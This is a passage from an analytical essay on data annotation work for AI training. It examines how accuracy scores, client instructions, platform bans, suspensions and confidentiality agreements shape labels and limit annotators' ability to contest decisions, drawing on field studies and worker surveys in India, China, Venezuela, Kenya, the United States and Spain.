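The most direct evidence that scores affected the data comes from a project to match products for price comparisons. When software could not match products with enough confidence, annotators decided whether two listings were for the same thing. One annotator, whom the researchers call Teju, could not tell whether a listing was for a film or a video game. The description resembled those of games she had seen, but there might have been both a film and a game with the same name. Her colleagues read both listings, and none of them was sure. Ram, another annotator,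 advised her to skip the task, because if their accuracy dropped they would have to attend a meeting and listen to a lecture.

Skipping protects the accuracy rate because it leaves no label for a reviewer to change. Suppose a team receives 900 easy pairs and 100 hard ones. If it labels them all, and the reviewer changes 9 of the easy labels and 30 of the hard ones, the team's accuracy rate is 96.1 per cent. If it skips the hard pairs and labels the easy ones no better than before, the rate rises to 99 per cent.

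If nobody else labels the skipped pairs, the model gets no training examples of the cases that people found hardest. The client may not discover this by testing the model, because test data prepared in the same way would also lack those pairs. The model could score well and still fail on hard pairs in use. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues point out that human judgement would be most valuable in these ambiguous cases.

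Skipping can still be the right decision, because an annotator who has no idea whether two products match gives the client better information by skipping than by guessing. A client who collected the skipped items could use them to find gaps in the guidelines, or pass them to someone who knew the products. The study does not report whether this client did so, or how often annotators skipped tasks. Ram, however, advised skipping as a way to avoid a lecture. In the researchers' account of the scene, nobody suggested asking a team leader, although annotators at other companies usually took doubts to someone more senior.

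### Help from the next desk

Teju's colleagues had spent time on her listing, but the tracker had nowhere to record that time. Annotators at both centres often asked for help in this way, by turning their screens towards the person beside them. They might ask whether a shopper was picking up an apple or putting it back, or whether a bottle was Coke or Dr Pepper. The images were often blurred and the products unfamiliar, so a colleague who had seen a similar case could help them avoid a mistake.

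On one occasion, three or four annotators worked together to check the bill of an adult who had entered a shop with three children. The children ran between the aisles and put items in the basket, and the adult took some items out again. Each annotator followed one child through the video. They then compared what they had seen and decided whether the bill was correct. The centre measured each answer as if one person had produced it, so its measures could not record how the group had reached this one.

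An annotator who helps a colleague falls behind on their own tasks. Managers did consider support for teammates when they judged goodwill, so Chandhiramowuli and colleagues go a little too far when they argue that the centres could not count collaboration. A helpful annotator might have gained something at the next review if a manager had noticed, but the tracker showed the lost time within the hour.

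Informal help is also not recorded in the label file. It may well improve a label, but a client who receives "Coke" will not learn that one annotator thought the bottle was Dr Pepper. These conversations are one of the few ways annotators can settle a doubt without asking a superior. If targets leave no time for them, the reviewer's opinion becomes more important.

### What the counts are good for

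Some of the measurement at the two centres was useful to annotators as well as managers. A sudden drop in the hourly count could reveal that the software was slow, or that someone did not understand a task and needed help. When an annotation tool stopped working for three hours, the team leader noted this in the daily report so the client could see why the team had finished less work. An error log can also reveal a misread rule before the annotator repeats the mistake hundreds of times.

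The project for shops without tills also needed quick answers because it supported billing in near real time. A shopper charged for a drink that a child had put back would have good reason to want someone to check the annotators' work.

Das, a junior team leader on the product-matching project, used the hourly tracker to predict careless work. If someone with a target of 250 products for the day had matched only 30 or 40 in the morning, he expected more errors in the afternoon as they hurried to catch up. This was a sensible use of the tracker, but they were hurrying because of the target. A manager who noticed the shortfall at noon could have lowered the target for that day instead of waiting for the errors.

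Chandhiramowuli and colleagues object to "total countability", the assumption that numbers can capture everything about the work, and argue that managers should treat any count as partial. Their observations support this, but there was no comparable team working without targets, so the observations do not show that targets made the centres' labels worse. A better test would be to give the same listings to annotators whose scores were at stake and to others whose scores were not, and see which group skipped more.

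### Fieldwork since 2023

Research in China supports the finding that accuracy often means agreement with somebody higher up. *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports fieldwork from January 2023 to January 2024. Zhang spent nine weeks of it as an intern in an annotation centre, and the team interviewed 16 workers. Clients typically required an accuracy rate above 95 per cent. Zimo, who had worked as both annotator and reviewer, said accuracy meant "meeting clients' requirements", which some clients set at 98 per cent and others at 99. Reviewers, quality inspectors and the client's own staff checked the work in turn, and could send it back if it fell short. Penalties for workers included pay deductions, suspensions and compulsory unpaid retraining.

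Careful work alone may not be enough to meet a threshold this high. Suppose 6 per cent of the items in a batch have two reasonable answers, and an annotator chooses the reviewer's answer half the time. Even with no mistakes on the other items, the annotator will score about 97 per cent, and a client who demands 98 will reject the batch. The annotator can reach 98 only by learning which answer the reviewer prefers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the term "precision labor" for the hidden work of reconciling such ambiguities to satisfy clients in *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training*, a fuller account of the fieldwork.

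Zhang and colleagues found that workers trying to reach the required accuracy sometimes deferred to software rather than to a person, and that people often treated the software's output as a possible authority on ground truth. If an annotator accepts a model's wrong answer because that answer is less likely to be sent back, the client may use it to train another model.

Managers' personal knowledge of workers can also be a means of control. A researcher who studied rural labelling centres in China for five years with Xia Bingqing of East China Normal University describes managers who knew when workers' children finished school and whose relatives were ill. In Sixth Tone's *Behind China’s AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers*, a project manager at a large technology company says the company spent years developing algorithms to allocate and manage the work, but found local managers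 more effective and much cheaper. Accuracy at company-owned centres reached 97 to 98 per cent, higher than at most outside suppliers, though these centres still used timers and sent work back for correction. The high accuracy may mean that the labels were better, or that workers had learned what one client wanted.

Fairwork (2025), a project that rates companies' working conditions, visited a centre in the Philippines run by the labelling company Appen, where it surveyed 129 of about 1,400 data workers and interviewed 14. One in five respondents struggled to meet their targets and received reprimands when they failed. Those who failed repeatedly had to go through an improvement programme, and could then receive warnings and eventually lose their jobs. The respondents were volunteers, so the proportion may be different in the whole workforce. The survey was about working conditions, and does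 not show whether workers who feared a reprimand labelled differently.

During the assessment, Appen stopped using software that monitored workers' screens, improved its appeals procedure and set up a forum where workers could discuss company policies. An appeals procedure may help someone who has received an unfair warning, but it would improve the labels more if annotators could also use it to remove errors that a reviewer had wrongly recorded against them.

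A separate report by Fairwork (2025) covers Sama, a labelling company in Kenya and Uganda. Sama did not allow the researchers to visit its offices or survey the whole workforce, so they recruited 32 current and recent workers through unions, other contacts and social media. Workers said that meeting targets or correcting rejected tasks could take time outside their paid hours. A reviewer who changes a rule or makes a mistake can then add to an annotator's unpaid work as well as lower their score. After Fairwork raised the problem, Sama changed its overtime policy to count this work as paid time.

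Sama also introduced an automated system that bases daily targets on the team's average performance. Unlike a one-hour trial, this can reflect how much people do when tired. But an average can also push targets upwards. If half the team completes 40 tasks and the other half 60, the average is 50, and if the slower half speeds up to reach 50, the next average is 55. The effect depends on how often Sama recalculates the target and what happens to people who miss it. Fairwork says the system is meant to keep expectations within standard working hours.

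Annotators at labelling companies in Noida and Gurugram, India, also described strict targets to the news outlet ThePrint. It found that many such firms had moved to remote work to save on office costs. Remote work may make it harder to get the kind of help Teju's colleagues gave her. At home, she would have had to send them the two listings and wait for replies while her hourly count fell behind.

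## What task instructions and platform rules show

A contractor who labels data through a platform usually has no colleague nearby or team leader to ask. Their only connection to the client may be the client's instructions and the platform's software. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) examined 210 instruction documents, interviewed 55 people and observed the work. They concluded that clients use instructions to impose their own ways of interpreting data, and that poverty leaves workers no option but to obey. The documents are good evidence of what clients asked for, but much weaker evidence of what workers did.

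### Where the 210 documents came from

The researchers studied three platforms used in Venezuela, which they call Tasksource, Workerhub and Clickrating. They also returned to the Buenos Aires labelling company where the petrol-station team had worked. They had no help from the platforms, so they signed up as workers, did some of the tasks, and found interviewees through Facebook and Discord groups. Some workers shared the instructions they had received, and the researchers found more instructions online. They interviewed 41 workers, six managers of labelling companies and eight people whose companies commissioned labels.

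*Dispositif* is the French philosopher Michel Foucault's term for a network of texts, practices and objects that makes one view of reality seem normal. Drawing on this idea, Miceli and Posada compared what clients wrote with what workers did and what the software allowed.

An earlier paper, *Wisdom for the Crowd* (Miceli and Posada, 2021), lists the sources of the 210 documents. A platform for self-driving-car tasks supplied 152 of them, nearly three-quarters, while a content moderation platform supplied 32, a search-engine platform 20 and the labelling company only 6. The most disputable instructions, however, deal with race and hate speech. Neither paper reports how many documents contained a particular category or warning, so the examples show what some clients demanded but not how common those demands were.

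### What the categories leave out

One face recognition task required workers to label each person with a single race from White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous, and to use "Ambiguous" only if they could not identify the person's race. The list has no category for someone whose parents belong to two of the groups, and many of the Latin American workers told the researchers that the categories made no sense to them. A client who receives the label "Ambiguous" also cannot tell whether the photograph was blurred or the person was clearly visible but did not fit the list.

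Another task offered "Male", "Female" and "Other" for a face inside a box, but "Other" meant that the box contained no face. A worker who was unsure of the person's sex had to guess, and the guess would look the same in the data as a confident answer.

A hate speech task on Workerhub offered only the labels "Hate Speech" and "None". Hate speech included negativity, discrimination or violence towards people because of a "protected attribute". According to Miceli and Posada, the client took these attributes from US law, which does not protect economic class. Under this rule, the comment "You lot ruin every neighbourhood you move into" is hate speech if "you lot" are immigrants, but not if they are wealthy buyers. A worker who could not tell which group was meant had no label for that. Another Workerhub task, on racism, let workers answer that they could not judge, so the platform could evidently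 offer such an option when a client wanted it.

Clients could also define a term so narrowly that it left out obvious cases. In a task that sorted images into racist and not racist, the researchers came across a meme that put Jewish figures in an oven. The client had told workers not to count this type of content as racist. The task had no separate category for antisemitism, which a company may have reasons to use, so images like this one would appear in a model's training data only as examples of "not racist".

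Some categories assumed that the worker was in the United States. "Foreign language" meant any language except English, including the workers' own, and all the examples of a "mail truck" belonged to the US Postal Service. In a search task on Clickrating, workers had to consider only the dominant or common meanings of a query such as "apple", unless they had a compelling reason to consider a minor one. The rule makes sense for judging search results in one country, but a worker in Caracas has to guess which meaning is dominant in another.

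Miceli and Posada also criticise how a social media company defined posts that were "building awareness". A post recommending a restaurant for its karaoke and food counted, but one that merely mentioned eating there did not, and neither did any political post. They see this as a sign of the client's commercial outlook, and it surely is, but a company may define its own labels. The definition would cause problems only if someone later used the dataset to study political campaigns and assumed the label had its ordinary meaning.

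One set of instructions for labelling road scenes changed during the project. Workers at first had to use the label "pedestrian" for anyone sitting on the ground, a bench or a ledge. The client then added the label "pedestrian lying down" for people lying on benches and for people lying or sitting on the ground, but left the old rule above the new one, so someone sitting on the pavement fitted both. Miceli and Posada point out that the client had at first forgotten that some people lie or sleep in the street. The correction also shows that clients sometimes revise their categories, although it is unclear from the document whether a worker had raised the problem or an engineer had noticed it.

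### Warnings of bans and lost pay

Instructions often included threats. One client described its task as a "high paying job" and warned that workers who did not give careful and accurate answers would "unfortunately be banned". Workers on a self-driving-car project had to inspect the laser scan of each scene before they started. If a fault in the client's recording made stationary objects seem to move, so that one looked at least 0.3 metres too big, the client could not use the scene. The worker would not be paid for that scene, even if they missed the fault and did the labelling.

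Another client assured workers that it valued their "individual opinion", then warned that it would ban and refuse to pay anyone who gave low-quality responses. A client can recognise some careless work, for example when workers contradict their own earlier answers. But it has no obvious way to tell a poor opinion from an unusual one, and a worker with an unusual opinion cannot know how the client will judge it.

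### From a qualification test to a ban

These threats are credible because platforms control contractors through a series of largely automated steps. A worker may first have to pass a qualification test. Tasksource trained people in week-long unpaid online courses, called "boot camps", and then evaluated them. Latin American coaches explained the instructions and trainees could ask them questions. Miceli and Posada describe coaches who explained the rules but did not change them, and they mention no way to contest a failed test.

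The software then allocates tasks. Clickrating restricted which jobs people in Venezuela could see, and one Workerhub task on hate speech was open only to accounts that had already received a payment. The study doesn't describe any way for workers to ask the platform why a task was missing. Instead, workers asked one another in online groups, where they shared links to good tasks and warned each other about faulty ones.

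Some of the tasks workers receive are gold questions, which already have a label on file. All three platforms compared workers' answers with these labels. Workers who do not know which tasks are gold questions cannot object to a label, even if it is wrong or the client has since changed the guidelines, and the person who set the label never hears their reasons.

Automatic scoring combines the gold questions with two other checks. The software shows a worker the same item again later and treats a different answer as a sign of spam. It also compares the worker's answers with other people's and treats the most common answer as correct. The evidence for this last check comes from interviews and earlier research on Mechanical Turk. All these checks can catch people who click at random, but they can also penalise careful workers. For example, a worker who rereads the definition and corrects an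 earlier mistake fails the repeat check.

Tasksource and Workerhub displayed the resulting accuracy score at the top of the screen. Tasksource evidently also gave some feedback, since one worker knew which objects she most often got wrong. But none of the three platforms let workers change the available labels or suggest new ones.

If a client or the software rejects the work, the worker may not get paid. Platform workers generally could not reply to the client. According to the 2021 paper, they could report a fault in the interface but had little room to improve the labels or raise ethical concerns. Clickrating was a partial exception because some of its tasks let workers explain their judgements in comments, which could be substantial. It is unclear from the study whether anyone answered these comments or changed a label because of them.

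The final penalty is losing access to a task or the whole platform. All the platform workers in the study reported that the software had often banned them from tasks after assessing their performance. A ban from the platform could cost them money they had already earned, because they could withdraw it only after reaching a minimum of 5 to 12 US dollars. Average earnings were about 20 dollars a week, so the lost money could be several days' income. The instructions offered no way to appeal, and one banned worker said even asking questions in the platform's chat channel could lead to a ban.

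At the Buenos Aires company, people carried out most of these steps, and the company helped its largest client write the instructions. Workers could ask a team leader or manager questions, but that person was not always free to answer. Some workers were uneasy when the same client wanted photographs of their identity cards and their relatives' cards to train software that detects forgeries. A manager had to reassure them without revealing too much of the client's plan, because the company had signed a confidentiality agreement.

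### How "accurate" comes to mean "expected"

Scores of this kind measure agreement, which usually matches the truth when the question is about a simple fact. Tasksource told trainees to "think like a machine", and gave an example where nobody would want annotators to improvise. A self-driving car might crash into a police car because a worker had labelled police cars as ordinary cars.

But the same score also depends on knowing the client's vocabulary. Yolima, a Tasksource worker, said that most of her mistakes concerned bathrooms. She could see what was in the picture, but lost marks when she labelled something as a shower and the client's categories, which she thought came from the United States, had a different name for it. In the race task, the "accurate" answer would be somebody else's guess about the race of a stranger in a photograph.

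An engineer at a German computer vision company, whom the researchers call Dean, defined noise as "what doesn't fit your guidelines". He said his team translated business requirements into labels because "the client is the king". This translation works only if the stored answers also follow the guidelines.

The stored answers may not always have matched the client's instructions. Gonzalo, who labelled hate speech on Workerhub, said that the client would not regard a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, and would mark a worker who disagreed as wrong. Yet the sentence is hostile to people because of their ethnicity, so the definition in the Workerhub document seems to cover it. Gonzalo may have been working on another task with different rules. If the definition was similar and his account is right, the stored answers contradicted the client's instructions, and workers who followed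 those instructions would have lost marks.

To protect their scores, some workers write guides in Spanish that translate the definitions, add examples and explain how to avoid a ban. The translations are useful because most of the interviewees had limited English and relied on tools such as Google Translate. Many of the groups also circulate guides that help people keep to the majority's answers. But shared guides make agreement less informative. If five workers choose the same label because they read the same guide, a client who takes a majority vote counts the judgment of the guide's author five times.

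### What a written rule can prove

The documents prove that clients offered these categories and made these threats, but not how often anyone carried out a threat. The interviews suggest that bans were common, but the interviewees came from online groups where people exchange advice on avoiding bans, and workers who had been in trouble may have been more likely to join. The documents don't mention appeals, but this is also weak evidence that workers could not appeal, since a platform could describe an appeals procedure in its terms of service or on a help page.

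Instructions also can't prove that workers followed them. A worker using a poor translation may break a rule without knowing it, and one using a colleague's guide may follow a different rule from the client's. Miceli and Posada argue that workers obeyed because they needed the income. Venezuelan workers earned 15 to 60 dollars a week on the platforms when, according to Miceli and Posada, the national minimum wage was worth about one dollar a month. With so much to lose, many plausibly gave the expected answer regardless of what they thought.

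### Contracts and powerful clients

Task instructions cover one job at a time, while contracts determine what workers can do about a rejection. In March 2026, Silva published *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* for SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies. Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 suppliers of data work. Suppliers that operate as platforms hire people as independent contractors and pay them for each task only if the client approves the work. The client who judges a label therefore saves money by rejecting it.

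Silva also cites a 2024 report by the news outlet Intercept Brasil that one platform used by Google required workers to give up their right to collective legal action. Few people would go to court alone over a batch of rejected tasks worth a few dollars, but hundreds of workers could challenge the same faulty gold question or rejection rule in a collective claim.

Suppliers are also in a weak position, because a single client may account for between 14 and 48 per cent of a supplier's revenue. Google provided about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue when it announced in 2024 that it was ending their contract. A year earlier, workers on the project had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it ended the contract to improve efficiency, and Silva does not establish that the pay rise was the cause. A supplier that could lose a third of its income has reason to be careful about telling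 a client that its categories are wrong.

That last step is an inference, because Silva studied pay and working conditions, not labels, and relied on press reports, union statements and company publications rather than the contracts. Some suppliers also disputed this account. Scale AI replied that its contractors choose when and how much they work, and that its safeguards keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage, but neither point affects who decides whether a label is acceptable.

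Posada has since developed the Venezuelan research into a book, *Platform Extractivism* (2026), which argues that labelling platforms are extractive and rooted in inequalities left by colonial rule. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, Hendrix (2026) asked why the book concentrated on Venezuela. Posada replied that a colleague's analysis of web traffic had shown surprisingly heavy use of labelling platforms there, and that few people were studying such workers in Latin America. The pandemic then forced Posada to do the research online in 2020 and 2021.

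The argument helps to explain why people put up with the rules on instructions, scores and bans. A platform that rejected good work without explanation might ordinarily lose workers to a competitor, but people in a collapsing economy have fewer alternatives. However, Posada again drew on three Venezuelan platforms, and the dates match those of the 2022 paper. The book probably draws on much of the same fieldwork to make a longer argument, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

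### What experienced managers recommend

Clients do not have to run projects this way, and professionals often advise the opposite. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) compiles recommendations from a workshop that the financial information company Bloomberg held with more than 30 experienced annotation managers. It advises managers to test draft guidelines by having several people label the same small set of items separately, then asking each of them how they interpreted the rules. Disagreement at this stage helps managers find unclear guidelines before anyone's score depends on them.

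Once work begins, managers should return mistaken items with a written explanation citing the relevant rule. If no rule covers the case, they should consider changing the guidelines. On tasks with objective answers, annotators should be able to send in questions, set the item aside and expect a reply within a stated time, such as 24 hours. Targets should allow for delays in answering. An annotator who was unsure whether a listing was for a film or a game could then have asked without falling behind.

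Tseng and colleagues distinguish an update to the guidelines, which clarifies a rule, from a modification, which changes or contradicts one. The new label for pedestrians was a modification because it moved people sitting on the ground from one category to another. On their advice, the product, engineering and annotation managers would all have had to approve the change, and the workers would have received written notice of the date the new rule took effect.

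The same guide supports considerable managerial control. It recommends that at least 5 per cent of tasks be gold questions that annotators cannot distinguish from the rest. Managers may rank annotators by the results and choose whether annotators see their own statistics. It advises managers not to encourage questions about subjective tasks, or about items that several people label separately, because the replies would influence the labels.

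This is a good reason not to tell annotators how offensive a comment is, but it doesn't justify ignoring a complaint that none of the labels fits. For training on subjective projects, Tseng and colleagues suggest a discussion after annotators have finished a number of items, which would let them criticise the categories without affecting the answers they had already given. But Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that managers have limited ability to communicate with individual workers on crowdsourcing platforms, where such a discussion may be most needed.

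Published advice shows that experienced managers consider written feedback and revised guidelines practical, so a client who provides neither cannot easily claim that they are impossible in large annotation projects. Like published instructions, though, the advice does not show what people do.

### Writing the documentation with workers

Some researchers have gone further by involving annotators in designing the process. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Jungs de Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied multilingual workshops in which journalists and activists annotated news coverage of gender-related violence over repeated rounds. They found that the workshops could encourage dialogue and disrupt the usual hierarchy of whose knowledge counts. The participants already had expertise in the subject and were in a very different position from contractors whose next task depends on a score.

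In *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), Miceli, Yang and colleagues tried something comparable inside labelling companies. They wanted to know what information should accompany a project if workers had a say in it. Over two and a half years, they worked with the Buenos Aires and Sofia companies from the 2019 fieldwork, drew on 33 interviews and held five workshops.

Workers at both companies wanted to know who the client was and what the data was for, which Ali had not known when he managed the car-damage project. They also asked for examples of difficult cases, a way for their feedback to reach clients, and a log of every change to a project, with the date of each change and the name of the person who recorded it. Workers at the Sofia company wanted to see the standards for accepting or rejecting their labels, since these could affect their pay.

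Managers had their own uses for written records. Eva, the founder of the Sofia company, said the records kept clients from introducing new requirements. Her company designed its forms for managers and clients. By then, most of its annotators were in Syria, worked through a partner organisation and knew little English, the language of the forms. The annotators saw only the guidelines, which the partner's managers translated into Arabic.

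At first, the Buenos Aires company's documentation mostly measured performance and included a scoreboard visible to everyone. After the researchers criticised this, the company set up a wiki for each project to preserve what teams had learned. Clients became interested and asked for additions, which made more work for the teams. Sole, a team leader, wondered whom she was writing for and said the focus was now on what the client wanted. Managers restricted access to the pages or kept them vague because clients demanded confidentiality. Some workers did not know they could read about other projects. Gathering the information for an update could take weeks.

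The workshops also showed how little clients knew about annotators' concerns. Three university researchers had commissioned labels for videos of a harbour, to train a system that would raise an alarm if somebody fell into the water. In a role-play, they had to suggest questions an annotator might ask, and their suggestions about categories, unusual cases and precision were sensible. The annotators said they would also want to know how much they would earn, and whether the data could harm the people in it or those who had to watch it.

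Arranging for annotators to speak freely was harder. Management in Buenos Aires repeatedly declined to include a client in the workshops and turned down a session for workers alone, citing scheduling problems. The annotators in Syria had a session without managers or clients. The researchers had planned to discuss the annotators' impressions of the workshops, but the annotators felt a more pressing need to discuss how to earn enough to support their families.

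## What workers report about raising objections

Surveys of data workers mostly cover pay, hours and health. Evidence about what happens when an annotator thinks an instruction, a label or a rejection is wrong tends to be indirect, such as a figure on suspensions or a story about an appeal. This evidence suggests that annotators can often leave a disputed task but seldom have a reliable way to get a decision changed.

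### Unclear standards and short timers

Some of the most detailed recent figures are from the United States. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) draws on a survey of 160 data workers, conducted between April and July 2025, and interviews with 15 of them. The report is by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), a part of the Communications Workers of America that organises people who work for Google's parent company and its contractors. The respondents worked for 28 companies, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and included some writers and moderators as well as annotators.

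Only 14 per cent said their employer had made it completely clear what they had to achieve to stay in good standing. Half found the measures somewhat unclear, and 36 per cent very unclear. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said the company expected 97 per cent accuracy, although its documents did not cover the wide range of AI responses that workers had to rate. Workers who lose marks for a label that the documents don't cover have no rule to cite in defence of it.

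A fact checker in Florida described three or four revisions of the instructions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75 per cent of all poor or unusable work. The fact checker had a reason to blame the instructions, but a client could test the guess by checking whether errors cluster around the dates of the revisions.

Time limits also leave annotators little time to object. Of the 69 per cent of respondents who had to meet an estimated time for each task, more than half thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60 per cent at least occasionally escalated or skipped tasks for this reason, and 33 per cent did so every week. The survey combined these two responses, which can have opposite effects on the data. Escalating a task gives someone else a chance to resolve the annotator's doubt, whereas skipping it, as Ram advised at the Indian centre,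 may leave no record of that doubt.

The people who answered may not be typical of US data workers. The researchers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks, where people with a grievance may be more likely to respond. The union was also campaigning for better terms at GlobalLogic. But workers who feared retaliation may not have responded. The survey is better evidence that these problems exist at several companies than of how common they are.

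### Suspended without a reason

Many labelling companies use automated systems that flag workers who miss a target and may suspend them until they pass another test. In the US survey, 31 per cent of respondents reported a suspension, which is inconsistent with the "nearly a quarter" given in the accompanying text. Of those who reported a suspension, 88 per cent received no pay while suspended. The figures don't distinguish suspensions for low accuracy from those for other reasons, such as a suspected second account.

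A former worker at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, logged in one February and found their account suspended for violating "community guidelines". The support team replied with what looked like an automated template. The worker then wrote to a favourite manager, mainly to say goodbye, and the manager got the account restored after the worker had gone three months without work. The worker concluded that an automated flag had been the only reason for the suspension. Nobody confirmed this, but a working appeals procedure would have made the manager's help unnecessary.

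Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said platforms give few details about suspensions because they don't want to help scammers, and objected that this punishes honest workers too. The platforms' concern is real. For *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), Huang, Fleisig and Klein surveyed Mechanical Turk workers and had to discard 59 of 207 responses as spam or incomplete. But a platform can tell workers which rule it thinks they broke without revealing how it caught them.

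Wrongful suspensions may be common in other kinds of platform work. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and the companies later cleared nearly half of them of wrongdoing. The share of suspended annotators who were later cleared would show how often automated checks remove careful workers, but a platform that never reconsiders suspensions would not discover its mistakes.

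### Avoiding clients who reject work

Huang and colleagues asked more directly about rejections. Their survey is three years old and covered only US workers, but it shows how people responded when they could not argue with a client. Unexplained rejections frustrated workers, and they looked for clients who rejected less. About 36 per cent said a client's record of approving work influenced whether they started a task, and 40 per cent said it influenced how much effort they made.

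Workers had good reason to be careful, because many clients admitted only those with very high approval rates. If a client requires 98 per cent, someone who has completed 10,000 tasks can have 200 rejections and still qualify, but someone who has completed 100 can have only two. New workers therefore have the most to lose from a client with unusual ideas about the right answer. If they avoid that client, it loses the people most likely to find its instructions strange and never learns why.

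The survey probably understates the problem. To take part, workers needed an approval rate of at least 97 per cent and 100 completed tasks, which excluded those who had suffered most from rejections. The researchers set these requirements lower than many clients do, to hear from people whom stricter filters exclude.

Workers also satisfied checks without doing what the client wanted. Some clients reject answers that arrive too quickly, and 22 per cent of respondents said their answers had been unfairly rejected for this reason. When a task had a minimum time, 41.5 per cent spent the leftover time on something else. A client who sees a plausible completion time may conclude that the worker thought hard about the answer.

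One in five respondents reported answering questions about offensive content untruthfully. The survey covered questionnaires as well as labelling, so the figure is not a rate of false labels. But it suggests that some people who object to a question give a false answer instead of complaining, and their answer looks like any other in the data.

When asked what would help with confusing questions about sentiment or other subjective matters, 69 per cent wanted to know the purpose of the question and half wanted more context. Workers at the Buenos Aires and Sofia companies had also asked what their data was for. Clients could provide this information without changing any labels or reconsidering rejected work, and doing so might prevent some disputes.

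### Whether expertise gives annotators more say

Clients now also hire highly qualified people to train their models. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists who work through platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, sometimes for more than 150 dollars an hour. According to Bianet, even these workers are expendable, and some of those in the US survey found that their expertise counted for little.

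A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that someone without that expertise had marked down their answer. The worker could appeal, but managers often avoided the effort an appeal took. The managers called it "a numbers game" and advised workers to raise their average by producing more good answers. Suppose an expert gets 5 out of 5 for 19 answers and 2 for a disputed one, an average of 4.85. Another 30 answers with full marks raise the average to 4.94, but the disputed answer still has a 2. If the client uses these marks as training data, the model learns from that 2.

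The reviewer may have been right, since the complaint could have been about a rule on length or format, on which a business expert has no special authority. Nobody can tell without seeing the answer, the guidelines and the reviewer's comment. The worker also objected more generally that the company treated subjective projects as objective.

Companies do not always use the expertise they recruit. A worker with a PhD said their employer had looked for experts in particular areas of biology, but that all but one of the tasks were the same as those given to people without advanced degrees. People who rate Google's Gemini model could previously pass a specialised question to someone with the right knowledge, but from late 2024 Google encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. As a result, a dangerous answer about heart medication might never reach a rater who knew it was dangerous.

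Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, said raters who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini instead of spending an hour researching it. Raters who do this may be using Google's model to grade its own output. An expert who disagrees could then be outnumbered by colleagues who all consulted Gemini.

Experts can have more influence when a project is designed to use their judgment, as with the senior expert who made the binding decisions for *OMIBench*. A doctor or lawyer hired to write answers for someone else to score doesn't have that power, whatever the hourly rate. High pay may make it harder to object, particularly for someone who took the work after losing a job.

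In *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (Rojas, 2025), an investigation for the news agency AFP, Scale AI defended its treatment of workers by pointing to an anonymous hotline and to workers' freedom to stop a task. A hotline is useful for reporting harassment or unpaid wages, but to get a label reconsidered, workers have to identify the task, which would probably reveal who they are. Workers who stop a task avoid giving an answer they disagree with, but someone else may then give it.

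### Annotators who study their own workplaces

Workers may be more open with a colleague than with a visiting researcher. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, annotators and moderators investigate their own workplaces, choose the questions and publish their findings as reports, films or comics. Milagros Miceli, who led the fieldwork in Buenos Aires and Sofia, launched the project with Adio Dinika. The project avoids one weakness of the Sofia study, where the company's founder proposed which annotators to interview.

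Several contributions describe workers who had little chance to respond to a decision. Mophat Okinyi studied how Kenyan workers were affected when the platform Remotasks shut down thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024. Ruba, a worker in Brazil, made a video about strict time and quality management and rules that were opaque to workers. A worker who loses an account may also lose the means to dispute tasks that a client has already rejected.

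In *This is Capitalism* (Data Workers' Inquiry, 2026), Luciana, who has labelled language data for several years, draws on her own experience and interviews with colleagues to report on outsourced workers for Apple in Spain. The workers described monotonous work, impossible productivity targets and pay that varied by language market, which she considers illegal. She also says the client makes outsourcing companies compete on price. As with other suppliers, that pressure may discourage her employer from questioning the client's instructions.

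Luciana and her colleagues have resisted through refusal, individual protests, lawsuits, collective action and unionisation. As employees in Spain, they have options that a contractor in Caracas may not have. A labour court can decide whether a company may pay Italian annotators less than German ones, but it is much less likely to decide whether an annotator correctly labelled a sentence as sarcastic. A worker could therefore win better pay and still have to accept the client's view of what counts as sarcasm.

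The Inquiry openly takes the workers' side, and Luciana says she wants to draw attention to abuses and win support. Her account is therefore likely to concentrate on what went wrong, though that doesn't make it false. The project is also not fully independent of the earlier fieldwork. Miceli had already argued in previous research that clients impose their interpretations on annotators, and if the worker-researchers reach similar conclusions, that may be partly because the two projects share people and ideas.

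### Associations and confidentiality agreements

Annotators have also formed organisations to press for changes they could not win individually. In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association campaigns for better pay, mental health services and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, told Koebler (*'AI Is African Intelligence'*, 2026) that he used to spend eight hours a day labelling pornography, then work a second job exchanging sexual messages with people while posing as various characters. The association held a large event in Nairobi in February 2026 to recruit members and help them tell their stories.

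A worker can say that a reviewer was wrong, but may break a confidentiality agreement by showing anyone the item, the guidelines and the correction. One worker in a US survey could not describe the job in enough detail for a CV. Reporting published by the Pulitzer Center found that confidentiality often leaves workers unsure which company they are working for, and therefore whom to complain to.

Researchers face the same obstacle, so surveys and testimony are weak evidence about whether labels are right. They can show that workers found a correction unfair or were afraid to contest it, but seldom whether the correction made the label worse. A client could let an outside expert judge a sample of rejected tasks in confidence and publish only how many rejections were mistaken. This would protect the client's trade secrets and test workers' complaints more fairly than another questionnaire would.

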